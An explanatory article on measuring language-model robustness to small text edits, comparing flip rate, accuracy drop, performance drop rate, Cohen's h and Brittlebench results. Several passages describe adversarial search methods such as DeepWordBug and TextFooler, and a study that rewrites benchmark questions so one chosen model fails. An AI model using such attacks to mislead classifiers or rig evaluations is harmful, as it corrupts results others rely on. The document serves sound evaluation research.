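# Stability metrics and accuracy under perturbation as measures of robustness in language models

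## What a text-perturbation test records

Robustness is a language model's ability to keep working when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A text-perturbation test measures it by running one model on many pairs of inputs, each made up of an original and a slightly edited copy, and comparing the results. Researchers run these tests because benchmarks, the standard question sets for scoring models, mostly contain clean text, while users write with typos, stray spaces and their own phrasing.

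A sentiment classifier labels a review as positive or negative. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million edited texts that made a classifier change its answer, includes an example based on the review "the acting is amateurish". The classifier labelled the original negative with 63.7% confidence. After one letter was changed, to "the acting is amateirish", it labelled the review positive with 82.1% confidence.

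The model processes both texts in the same way. It splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a typo can change where the splits occur. Each layer then computes a vector of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. The model uses the last representation to compute a score for each label and gives the label with the higher score as its answer. The tester then compares this answer with the gold label, which is the answer the dataset counts as correct (here, "negative").

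A tester can therefore compare the two runs by their representations, by their answers, or by whether each answer matches the gold label. All three differ in the example, but a change in one does not always change the next. A representation can move without crossing the boundary between "positive" and "negative", which leaves the answer the same. On a multiple-choice question, a model can switch from one wrong option to another, which changes the answer but not its correctness. However, if the last representation is exactly the same for both texts and the model picks its answer without randomness, the answer is also the same. If the answer and the gold label are both the same, so is the correctness.

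*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's internal representations carry information beyond what its outputs show. In four models of 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters, Korean typos shifted these representations in a recognisable pattern, different from the one that accompanies ordinary wrong answers. A linear classifier using the representations could detect kinds of typo that were absent from its training data.

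A perturbation is a small edit to an input text. Clean accuracy is the share of unedited inputs that the model answers correctly, and perturbed accuracy is the same share for edited inputs. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, and the retained ratio is perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A flip is a change in the answer between an input and its edited version, whether or not either answer is correct. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose answer flips, and output consistency is the share that get the same answer in every version tested. Invariance means that a representation or an answer does not change.

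The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only a change from a right answer to a wrong one as a "flip". In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) uses "Stability" for an accuracy score that weights larger edits more heavily, so a model that kept the same wrong answer throughout would score zero.

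### Kinds of edit

Most edits belong to one of five kinds.

| Kind of edit | A version of "the acting is amateurish" |
|---|---|
| Character | the acting is amateirish |
| Word | the acting is unskilled |
| Paraphrase | the cast perform like beginners |
| Added irrelevant text | the acting is amateurish. I saw the film on a Tuesday. |
| Prompt format | the original words inside quotation marks, or after several blank lines |

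The kind of edit affects the result a good deal. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded how much accuracy fell under the most damaging edit of each kind. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.49 points to edits of characters and words and 0.38 points to paraphrases. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.61 points to padding (extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt) and none to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues caution that the paraphrase losses may be small because the separate language model that wrote the paraphrases made the questions easier by standardising their wording.

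Even two tests of "typos" may not be comparable, because research groups tend to write their own editing code, and small differences in that code affect the scores. *perturber* (2026), a shared catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families, is an attempt to standardize the definitions.

Tests also differ in whether they choose edits at random or by search. Random edits don't depend on the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), for example, uses a generator that imitates human typing slips on each language's keyboard layout. In a search, an algorithm tries many edits on the model under test and keeps one that makes it fail. These edits are usually called adversarial. The twelve algorithms used for TCAB could try up to 500 versions of each text. One of them, DeepWordBug, ranks words by their importance to the classifier and garbles letters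 in the top ones. It changed the classifiers' answers on 79% of the movie-review sentences it attacked, all of which they had labelled correctly before the edit. The same classifiers were right on about 92% of unedited sentences from that dataset.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested whether edits chosen by a search algorithm change a model's output more than random edits do. They let the algorithm replace tokens in a passage, put random tokens at the same positions in a second copy, and compared the text that the model generated after each. At an edit rate of 5%, GPT-2's continuation differed from its continuation of the unedited passage by 0.18 after random edits and by 0.25 after searched ones, on a scale where 0 means identical text. The searched edits changed the output more in all six models tested, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion parameters.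 In GPT-2, at an edit rate of 30%, they also moved the representations further. The study used no gold labels, so these results don't measure correctness.

Random edits estimate how often a model fails on ordinary messy input, while searched edits show whether a damaging edit exists close to the original text, so their failure rates are not comparable. Searched edits can also make a comparison between models unfair, because the search may have run against only one of them. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) aims for this effect by rewriting exam questions so that one chosen model fails while the others keep their scores.

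### Correct outputs and consistent outputs

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) derive two requirements from the dictionary sense of "robust", which is performing without failure under varied conditions. The model must have high accuracy, and its outputs must stay the same when the input changes in irrelevant ways.

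A model can meet either requirement without the other. A classifier that answers "positive" to every text never changes its answer because of a typo, but it gets every negative review wrong, with or without typos. Another classifier might label 90 of 100 reviews correctly when they are clean and 90 correctly when they contain typos, but make its ten mistakes on different reviews each time. Its accuracy doesn't drop, yet 20 of its answers flip. If a model labels every clean and edited text correctly, its answers cannot flip, provided the edits don't change the gold labels.

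Nanda and colleagues also point out that someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. In most robustness research this is a human, whom they describe as an unstated reference model, so an edit counts as meaningless if a person perceives no difference. They propose using a second neural network as the reference instead, and their measure STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations) builds on that idea to compare the representations of two models. They regard invariant representations as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The classifier that always answers "positive" illustrates why invariance is not sufficient, since it could give every text the same vector. They offer the claim that invariance is necessary as an intuition, and whether it holds depends on how much invariance one demands, because a model's representations can change a fair amount without changing its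 answer.

### When an edit changes the right answer

Flip rate and perturbed accuracy both depend on the assumption that the edit doesn't change the gold label. In one TCAB example, a search algorithm changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive, which is correct for the new sentence. Flip rate still counts the change as instability, and perturbed accuracy counts it as an error if the tester still uses the old label. A classifier that had kept answering "negative" would have scored perfectly on both measures despite misreading the edited sentence.

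Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the right answer has not changed, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. In their example of obstinacy, a classifier that detects duplicate questions correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with another question about the main difference between the two. When "sameness" replaced "difference" in the first question, the classifier still answered "duplicate", and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

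Training a model to ignore word changes that shouldn't affect its answer can make it ignore more of the changes that should. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that was then a standard base for classifiers, to withstand synonym swaps in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym swaps found by search at changing the model's answer fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym swaps, which succeed when the model keeps an answer that should change, rose from 56% to 63%. The synonym test alone would not have revealed this increase. The antonym figures are approximate because, as they acknowledge, not every antonym swap changes the correct label, but the same pattern appeared with a second model, RoBERTa.

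Representations can also be too stable. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change what almost any picture showed without changing an image classifier's hidden activations. A representation measure alone would have recorded perfect invariance.

How common the problem is depends on where the edits come from. It seems rare for ordinary edits, meaning those not found by searching for ones that make the model fail. Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the gold answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with the riskiest types of edit, such as typos and split words, and it marked five as failures. In those five, the edit had changed a word or symbol that was essential to the question's logic, as when it split "greater than". Three human annotators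 checked a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports a more indirect test of added text. Across 26 models, extra context did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers to a set of statistics questions. Some additions could still have helped and others misled the models, with the effects cancelling out in the average.

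Edits found by search preserve the original label less often, though the evidence conflicts. Asthana and colleagues had crowd workers rate 5,581 of their edited texts. The original label still applied to 67.6% of them, including about 81% of abusive comments but only about half of the sentiment texts. The sentiment figure is low partly because a positive or negative text that the workers rated as neutral counts as a lost label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the search algorithm TextFooler, reports that human labels for original and edited texts agreed 92% of the time for movie reviews and 85% for an inference task, with 100 edited texts for each. TCAB also includes TextFooler, but none of its twelve algorithms preserved the label in more than 73.9% of texts across all datasets. Differences in texts and scoring probably explain only part of the gap.

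The results also depend on what raters are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people directly whether an edit preserves the meaning, instead of how similar two texts are. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters who were asked a question of this sort tended to answer that the new word did not preserve the meaning. Such answers do not prove the labels wrong, because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Still, searched edits are probably less likely than random ones to preserve the correct label, because the search keeps whatever changes the classifier's answer, and changing the meaning is a good way to do that.

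Some tests deliberately change the right answer, so a model that keeps its original answer is wrong. Golsefid includes questions with an impossible premise, to which the right response is to refuse or to point out the problem. All four models in that study did badly on these questions, mostly computing an answer anyway. *NumPert* (2025) alters the numbers in true claims to make the claims false and scores models by their accuracy on the new labels. A flip rate would be useful in either setting only if more flips counted as better.

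### Robustness as bounded word substitution

The most formal definitions of robustness for text come from research on images, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) argue in *The King is Naked* that they fit language badly. These definitions use embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. A model f is robust at an embedded text x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. This condition does not include a gold label, so it requires only consistency.

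They object first that nearly all the points within that distance correspond to no word, so a model can fail the condition because of a vector that nobody could type. A stricter version admits only points that are real words, but it still allows only word-for-word replacement. It covers changing "the movie was good" to "the film was nice", but not to "an enjoyable thriller". Their most damaging objection concerns the gold label. Embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do. A neighbourhood large enough to contain useful synonyms may therefore also contain opposites, and the definition then requires the model to give both the same answer.

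They instead propose what they call semantic robustness. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new texts from an old one, and an idealised judge (in practice a human, or a template with a known label) makes sure that each new text still has a right answer. The model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the new texts is at least p − τ, where p is its performance on the task and τ is a small margin. "The movie was not good" is then a fair test of a model that got "the movie was good" right, and passing it requires a changed answer. Because the definition requires only that answers be correct, not that they stay the same, it avoids the problem of labels that change when a text is edited, but it needs a correct label for every edited text.

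The objection to raw embedding distance does not apply to tests that edit the text itself, such as typo tests, but the objection about opposites applies to any word swap chosen because the words' embeddings are close.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiments partly support the criticism. They took small networks of about 40,000 parameters and trained some of them to keep their answers the same within the distance ε (robust training). On template sentences containing a negation, the fully connected networks scored 40% with ordinary training and 39% or 42% with robust training, depending on ε. The convolutional networks rose from 38% to 50% or 47%, which is no better than the 50% expected from random guessing. BERT was about as accurate as the small networks on ordinary reviews, but it scored 79% on the negation templates without any robust training. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tentatively attribute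 this to its much larger pre-training on text.

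## Accuracy under perturbation and how it is scored

Accuracy-based tests score a model's answers against the gold labels before and after an edit to the input, then summarize the comparison in one number. Five such numbers are common. To see how they differ, suppose a model answers ten questions in three versions: the original, a copy with typos and a copy with extra spaces.

| Questions | Original | Typos | Extra spaces |
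|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | right |

Clean accuracy is 0.8. Perturbed accuracy is 0.6 with typos, 0.9 with extra spaces, and 0.75 on average.

| Score | Formula | Typos | Extra spaces | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
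| Retained ratio | perturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.94 |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − retained ratio | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.06 |
| Attack success rate | right answers made wrong ÷ answers right at first | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Worst-case accuracy | share of questions right in every version, original included | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the first three scores use the average perturbed accuracy, and an attack succeeds if either edit makes a right answer wrong.

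All five scores need gold labels. The first three need only two accuracies, so anyone can compute them from published results without seeing individual answers, but they reflect only the net change. With extra spaces, the model's answer to question 8 changed from right to wrong, and its answers to questions 9 and 10 changed from wrong to right. The drop of −0.10 shows only the net gain of one correct answer.

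Calculating attack success rate requires the answers to individual questions. The rate leaves out every question that the model got wrong at first, so it doesn't measure improvements. Extra spaces raised the model's accuracy, for example, but their attack success rate is still 12.5%. The performance drop rate equals the attack success rate minus the ratio of wrong answers that the edit corrected to answers that were right at first. For extra spaces, that is 0.125 − 2/8 = −0.125. The typos corrected no answers, so their two scores are equal.

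Measuring worst-case accuracy takes a lot of compute because the model must answer every version of every question. The score equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), provided that an attack counts as successful whenever the model gets any version wrong. With both edits, this gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A question the model gets wrong in one version out of fifty counts the same as one it gets wrong in all fifty. Adding versions can lower the score but never raise it, so two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same number of versions, made in the same way. None of the five scores changes when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

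The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attack success rate as central to adversarial testing. The 79% that DeepWordBug reached on movie reviews is one such rate. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) prints the formula for this rate as a sum of fractions, one per question, whose denominator is 1 if the model was initially right and 0 if it was wrong. Read literally, the formula divides by zero whenever the model was initially wrong. The 2023 survey presumably means the sum of the numerators divided by the sum of the denominators, as in the table above.

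Accuracy drops reported as percentages can also be ambiguous. *Robustness in Large Language Models* gives a "20% accuracy drop" as a sign of poor generalisation. For a model with a clean accuracy of 50%, that could mean a fall of 20 percentage points, to 30%, or a fall of one fifth, to 40%.

### Performance drop rate

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the performance drop rate to compare tasks with different units and starting levels. It scored classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1 (the overlap between the words of the answer and those of a reference answer) and translation by BLEU (the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation). A ten-point drop doesn't mean the same thing on each scale. Even for accuracy alone, a model that falls from 90% to 80% loses a ninth of its correct answers, while one that falls from 20% to 10% loses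 half.

Zhu and colleagues edited the instruction that comes before each question, such as a request to classify the sentiment, so a single edit could affect every answer in a dataset. Their formula is

PDR = 1 − (Σ M with the edited instruction) ÷ (Σ M with the original instruction),

where M is the score of one answer and both sums run over the whole dataset. They used seven methods of editing. The two that replaced words did the most damage, with average rates of 0.31 and 0.33. Appending irrelevant text such as "and true is true" had an average rate of 0.11.

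The averages for individual models ranged from 0.69 for Vicuna 13B to 0.08 for UL2 and GPT-4. GPT-4's figure is probably too favourable, because Zhu and colleagues searched for damaging edits on ChatGPT and reused them on GPT-4 to save money. They also attacked only the three instructions of each type that had scored best before editing. Some of those instructions will have scored well partly by luck, so a little of the measured drop may be regression to the mean.

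*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) objects that the rate treats equal gains and losses unequally. If a score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the rate is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the rate is 1 − 0.8/0.1 = −7. Their average is about −3.1, which looks like a large improvement even though the gain and the loss cancel out.

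They accept that scores seldom rise under adversarial edits, but expect rises to be common under the ordinary edits they study. The problem can appear in adversarial tests too. When Zhu and colleagues tested Vicuna on edits that one method had found using T5, the average rate was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a single rate of −1.39 is possible only if the clean accuracy was below 42%. A few cases with very low clean accuracy could account for most of that average.

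Their second objection is that the rate is undefined when the original score is zero and the edited score is not. Ackerman and colleagues compute the rate for each question separately, so this happens whenever the model gets the original wrong and an edited version right. Testers usually leave such questions out. In the ten-question example, they would leave out questions 9 and 10, and the average over the other eight would be (3 × 0.5)/8 = 0.19. The rate computed from dataset totals for the same answers is 0.06, so leaving out the two improvements makes the drop look three times as large.

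This second objection matters little for Zhu and colleagues' formula, which divides by zero only if the model gets no clean question right. The first objection applies to both versions in principle. But in Ackerman and colleagues' own experiments, each original question is marked right or wrong, so its score is 0 or 1 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 can't happen. The unequal treatment in those experiments comes only from the missing improvements.

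### Cohen's h as a replacement

Ackerman and colleagues propose using Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. The calculation goes as follows.

1. For each question, take the score on the original, s₀, and the average score on its edited versions, s₁.
2. Transform both with ψ(s) = 2 arcsin(√s), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. This gives ψ(0) = 0, ψ(0.5) = π/2 and ψ(1) = π.
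3. Subtract: h = ψ(s₁) − ψ(s₀). A negative value means that the edits lowered the score.
4. Divide by π, so that the result lies between −1 and 1.
5. Average over all questions. To measure the size of the changes regardless of direction, drop the minus signs before averaging.

In the example, questions 6, 7 and 8 each go from 1 to 0.5 and receive −0.5. Questions 9 and 10 go from 0 to 0.5 and receive +0.5. The average is −0.05, and the average absolute value is 0.25.

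This removes both faults. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5, the reverse gives +0.5, and the measure is defined when the starting score is zero. But plain subtraction also removes them. The difference s₁ − s₀ treats gains and losses alike, is always defined, and gives the same two averages in the example. The case for Cohen's h over the ordinary accuracy drop must therefore rest on the stretching and the thresholds that come with it.

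Differences near 0 and 1 are stretched because chance variation is smaller there, which makes a given difference easier to detect. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 counts as 0.295, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as only 0.141. This makes sense for deciding whether a change is real, but it is less clearly right for deciding how much the change matters, since both falls mean 20 extra errors per 100 answers.

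The stretching also makes the score depend on how many edited versions each question has. Suppose a model gets every original question right and fails each edited version independently with 10% probability. The expected loss is 0.10 with one edited version per question and about 0.16 with ten, whereas plain subtraction gives 0.10 in both cases. Ackerman and colleagues have about 13 edited versions per question in one dataset and 8 in another, so their scores are not strictly comparable between datasets.

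The thresholds are rules of thumb from general statistics. On the scale from −1 to 1, a change of less than about 0.064 is at most "very small", and one between 0.064 and 0.159 is "small". The thresholds give testers a common vocabulary, which the performance drop rate lacks, but they don't show how much instability is acceptable for a particular use of a model.

Ackerman and colleagues applied the measure to seven open models on factual questions (PopQA), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and the detection of abusive statements (SIGA). The edits included typos, changes of case, paraphrases and, for BoolQ, irrelevant passages. The directional averages lay between −0.07 and 0, while the average sizes of the changes lay between 0.04 and 0.18. On PopQA, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell only from 37% to 33%. Its directional average was −0.04 but the average size of its changes was 0.15, so many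 of the gains and losses had cancelled out.

The choice of average can change the conclusion. Ackerman and colleagues write that paraphrases lowered Llama 3's performance more than superficial edits did on all three datasets. But on PopQA, its accuracy was lower with superficial edits (32%) than with paraphrases (34%). Paraphrases had the larger effect on that dataset only if gains and losses both count as instability.

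Neither average measures whether the answers are correct, so Ackerman and colleagues report accuracy alongside them. Flan-T5-XXL was among the most robust models by this measure, with an average change of only 0.06 on PopQA, but it answered 13% of the original questions correctly.

### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues published in March 2026, has fifteen edits. Six change characters or words: typos, deletion of common words such as "the", spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words and split words. Three add padding, three add context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and three paraphrase the question. Some edits are heavy by default. The typo edit, for example, has a 50% chance of altering each word.

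The six benchmarks are MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic). For each group of edits, Romanou and colleagues report the maximum drop and the range. The maximum drop is the accuracy lost under the most damaging edit. The range is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, with the clean score included. In the ten-question example, the maximum drop is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the range is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

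The table gives clean accuracy (%) and maximum drops (percentage points), averaged over the six benchmarks, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Characters and words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
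| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0 |

Changes to characters or words lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Padding produced much larger differences between models. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points, while the open-weight models lost between 5 and 22. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3 8B lost more than twice as much to padding as the smaller Qwen3 4B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.87% with quotation marks around the prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its accuracy could hardly have fallen further, so the drop may understate the effect of the perturbation.

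The range adds information to the maximum drop when edits raise accuracy. Adding quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.87 points, but padding with spaces raised it by 1.46, so its range for padding was 3.32 points. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, so its maximum drop was zero, but its range was 2.37 points.

Both measures are based on extreme results, so they tend to grow with the number of edits in a group. The character and word group has six edits and each of the others has three, which tends to make its values slightly higher. The differences between models are also uncertain, because accuracy losses vary so much from one benchmark to another. The 95% interval for the effect of character and word edits runs from 4.22 to 10.12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.08 to 17.22 for GPT-5.

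The open-weight figures warrant more caution because they differ between versions of the paper. One version gives Qwen3 32B a clean accuracy of 54.76%, compared with 81.53% in the table. The commercial models' clean scores are the same in both versions.

Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning before answering, under three of the most damaging word-level edits. Reasoning helped only slightly, reducing the model's accuracy drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

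On tasks where the model writes out its answer, accuracy can drop even when the model understands the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.20% to 0.92% when characters and words in the prompts were edited. The models copied split words from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs failed to run even where the logic was sound.

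### Changes in ranking

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit. A single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. That figure includes even minor changes, so they also report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.94, and swapping all three neighbouring pairs lowers it to 0.83.

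Without worked examples in the prompt, spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, or roughly one or two such swaps per benchmark. Quotation marks gave 0.67 and line breaks 0.63, which means substantial reordering. Rankings held up better with worked examples, but the correlation was still only 0.74 for both quotation marks and line breaks. A ranking on clean text therefore seems to be a fair guide to the ranking under only some edits.

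### Separating sensitivity from question difficulty

A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because edits change its performance on the same question. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by giving each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and arranging the results in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version, including the original. The variance of the whole grid is then the sum of two parts:

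Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

Here Y is the score, 0 or 1, D is the question and P is the version. The first part measures how much the average score over all versions differs between questions, which reflects difficulty. The second part is the variance across versions of the same question, averaged over all questions, which reflects sensitivity to edits. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second part.

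In the ten-question example, the total variance is 0.179, of which 0.068 comes from difficulty and 0.111 from the edits. The brittleness score is the edits' share of the total, here 62%. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the variances before dividing.

The edits accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are hard to interpret without the total variance, because even an excellent model can have a high brittleness score. If a model answered 100 questions in 16 versions each and got only one of the 1,600 answers wrong, it would score 94%, because almost all of its tiny variance would come from differences between versions of that one question.

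When the same calculation is done for each benchmark and summed over the models, edits account for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty accounts for most of it on the other four. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, and so now differ mainly in robustness. The score can't establish this, because it adds up variances within each model and doesn't compare models. Guessing could also produce a high share for edits, since an edit can easily change a model's response to a question the model doesn't know the answer to.

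Romanou and colleagues also note that harsher edits would raise every brittleness score, so the scores are comparable only between models tested on the same edits. They add that they ran each version once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts as sensitivity to the edits.

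## Prediction flips and their relation to accuracy drop

Flip-based measures compare a model's answers with each other and need no gold labels. For N inputs, each with one edited copy,

flip rate = (number of inputs for which f(x) ≠ f(x′)) ÷ N,

where f(x) is the model's answer to the original and f(x′) its answer to the edited copy. Unlike the accuracy-based scores, it counts a switch from one wrong answer to another.

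When each question has more than two versions, testers combine the comparisons in different ways. The average flip rate is the share of edited versions that get a different answer from the original. Pairwise consistency is the share of all pairs of versions that get the same answer. Output consistency is the share of questions whose versions all get the same answer. Suppose a model answers "B" to 23 versions of a question and "C" to one. Pairwise consistency is 253 ÷ 276 = 0.92, and the question does not count towards output consistency. The average flip rate depends on which version got the "C". If it was an edited version, one comparison in 23 is a flip (4%), but if it was the original, all 23 are.

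Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, use output consistency as their main measure of robustness. They gave nine open-weight models 24 versions of each question, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two settings for output randomness. As a baseline, they calculated how often all 24 answers would agree if each were right independently with a probability p equal to the model's accuracy. This is about p²⁴, or 48% for an accuracy of 97% and under 1% for an accuracy of 80%. On film reviews, the models were 81% to 94% consistent, compared with a baseline of 33% to 54%.

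A model can easily beat this baseline. For example, a model that always answers 97 of 100 questions correctly, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other three, has 97% accuracy and 100% output consistency. The gap arises mostly because some questions are harder than others, so errors fall on the same questions across versions.

Output consistency is never lower than worst-case accuracy, because a question answered correctly in every version also gets the same answer in every version. The difference between the two is the share of questions that get the same wrong answer in every version. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count such questions as robust, because their definition requires only that the answers agree. They are more cautious about measures based on scores, since a model can give several different wrong answers across all 24 versions of a question without its score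 changing.

### CheckList's invariance test

Testing language models for unchanged answers, without labels, owes much to CheckList, a method from *Beyond Accuracy* that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software engineering. Programmers often don't know a program's correct output, but they may know how two outputs should be related. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that a program gives the same result for x and π − x. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. CheckList's invariance test applies the idea to text. The tester makes an edit that should preserve the label, and the model fails if its prediction changes.

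Ribeiro and colleagues ran the test on three commercial sentiment classifiers and two research models, using unlabelled tweets about airlines. The table gives the failure rates in per cent.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
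| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The figures in the table count a changed prediction as a failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. This excludes cases where the probability was close to the decision threshold and a tiny shift changed the prediction, so the true flip rates are at least as high as these figures.

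The test still assumes that the edit doesn't change the right answer. CheckList has a separate test for edits that should change the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive, but when Ribeiro and colleagues added negative phrases like this, Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. This test doesn't need labels either, and it covers some of the edits for which a flip rate would be misleading.

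### From flips to accuracy drop

With gold labels, every flip falls into one of three groups. Let b be the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, c the share that go from wrong to right, and w the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Assume that each question has one right answer and that the edit doesn't change it. The model loses b and gains c, so

accuracy drop = b − c
flip rate = b + c + w.

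Subtracting the size of the change in accuracy from the flip rate leaves twice the smaller of b and c, plus w. This can't be negative, so the flip rate is never smaller than the size of the change in accuracy. The two are equal only when w is zero and the flips are either all from right to wrong or all from wrong to right.

On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer to give, so w is zero. Adding and subtracting the two equations then gives

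b = (flip rate + accuracy drop) ÷ 2
c = (flip rate − accuracy drop) ÷ 2.

Take two models that each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and suppose that each gets 800 right before the edit.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 770 | 690 |
| Right, then wrong | 30 | 110 |
| Wrong, then right | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong both times | 190 | 110 |
| Perturbed accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy drop | 2 points | 2 points |
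| Flip rate | 4% | 20% |
| Attack success rate | 3.75% | 13.75% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy drop, retained ratio and performance drop rate, but B's flip rate is five times as high. The formula gives the share of answers that the edit changed from right to wrong as (0.04 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.03 for A and (0.20 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.11 for B. Readers can therefore work out b and c for a two-answer task from the published flip rate and accuracy drop, without seeing the individual answers.

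With more than two possible answers, the flip rate and accuracy drop no longer determine b, the share of answers that change from right to wrong, because a flip can also go from one wrong answer to another (w). If a model on a four-option test has B's flip rate of 20% and drop of 2 points, w could be anywhere from 0 to 18%, with b falling from 11% to 2% as w rises. The tester has to count right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong flips separately.

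The flip rate also limits how much accuracy can have changed, even without labels. If an edit flips 3% of predictions, accuracy changes by at most 3 points in either direction. The flip rate gives a much weaker lower bound on the drop. On a two-answer task, c can't exceed the clean error rate, so the drop is at least the flip rate minus twice that error rate. Ribeiro and colleagues found that typos changed 18.2% of the answers of a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Its accuracy on the standard test was 91.1%. If the edited questions were as hard as those in the standard test, its accuracy fell by at least 18.2 − 2 × 8.9 = 0.4 points, and possibly by as much as 18. For RoBERTa, typos changed 12.0% of the answers and accuracy on the standard test was 91.3%. The lower bound is then negative, so its accuracy might have risen.

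A constant classifier, such as one that answers "positive" to every text, has b = c = w = 0, so its flip rate and accuracy drop are both zero, and its retained ratio and output consistency are both 1. Its poor performance shows only in its accuracy, which on a balanced two-label test is 50% both before and after the edit.

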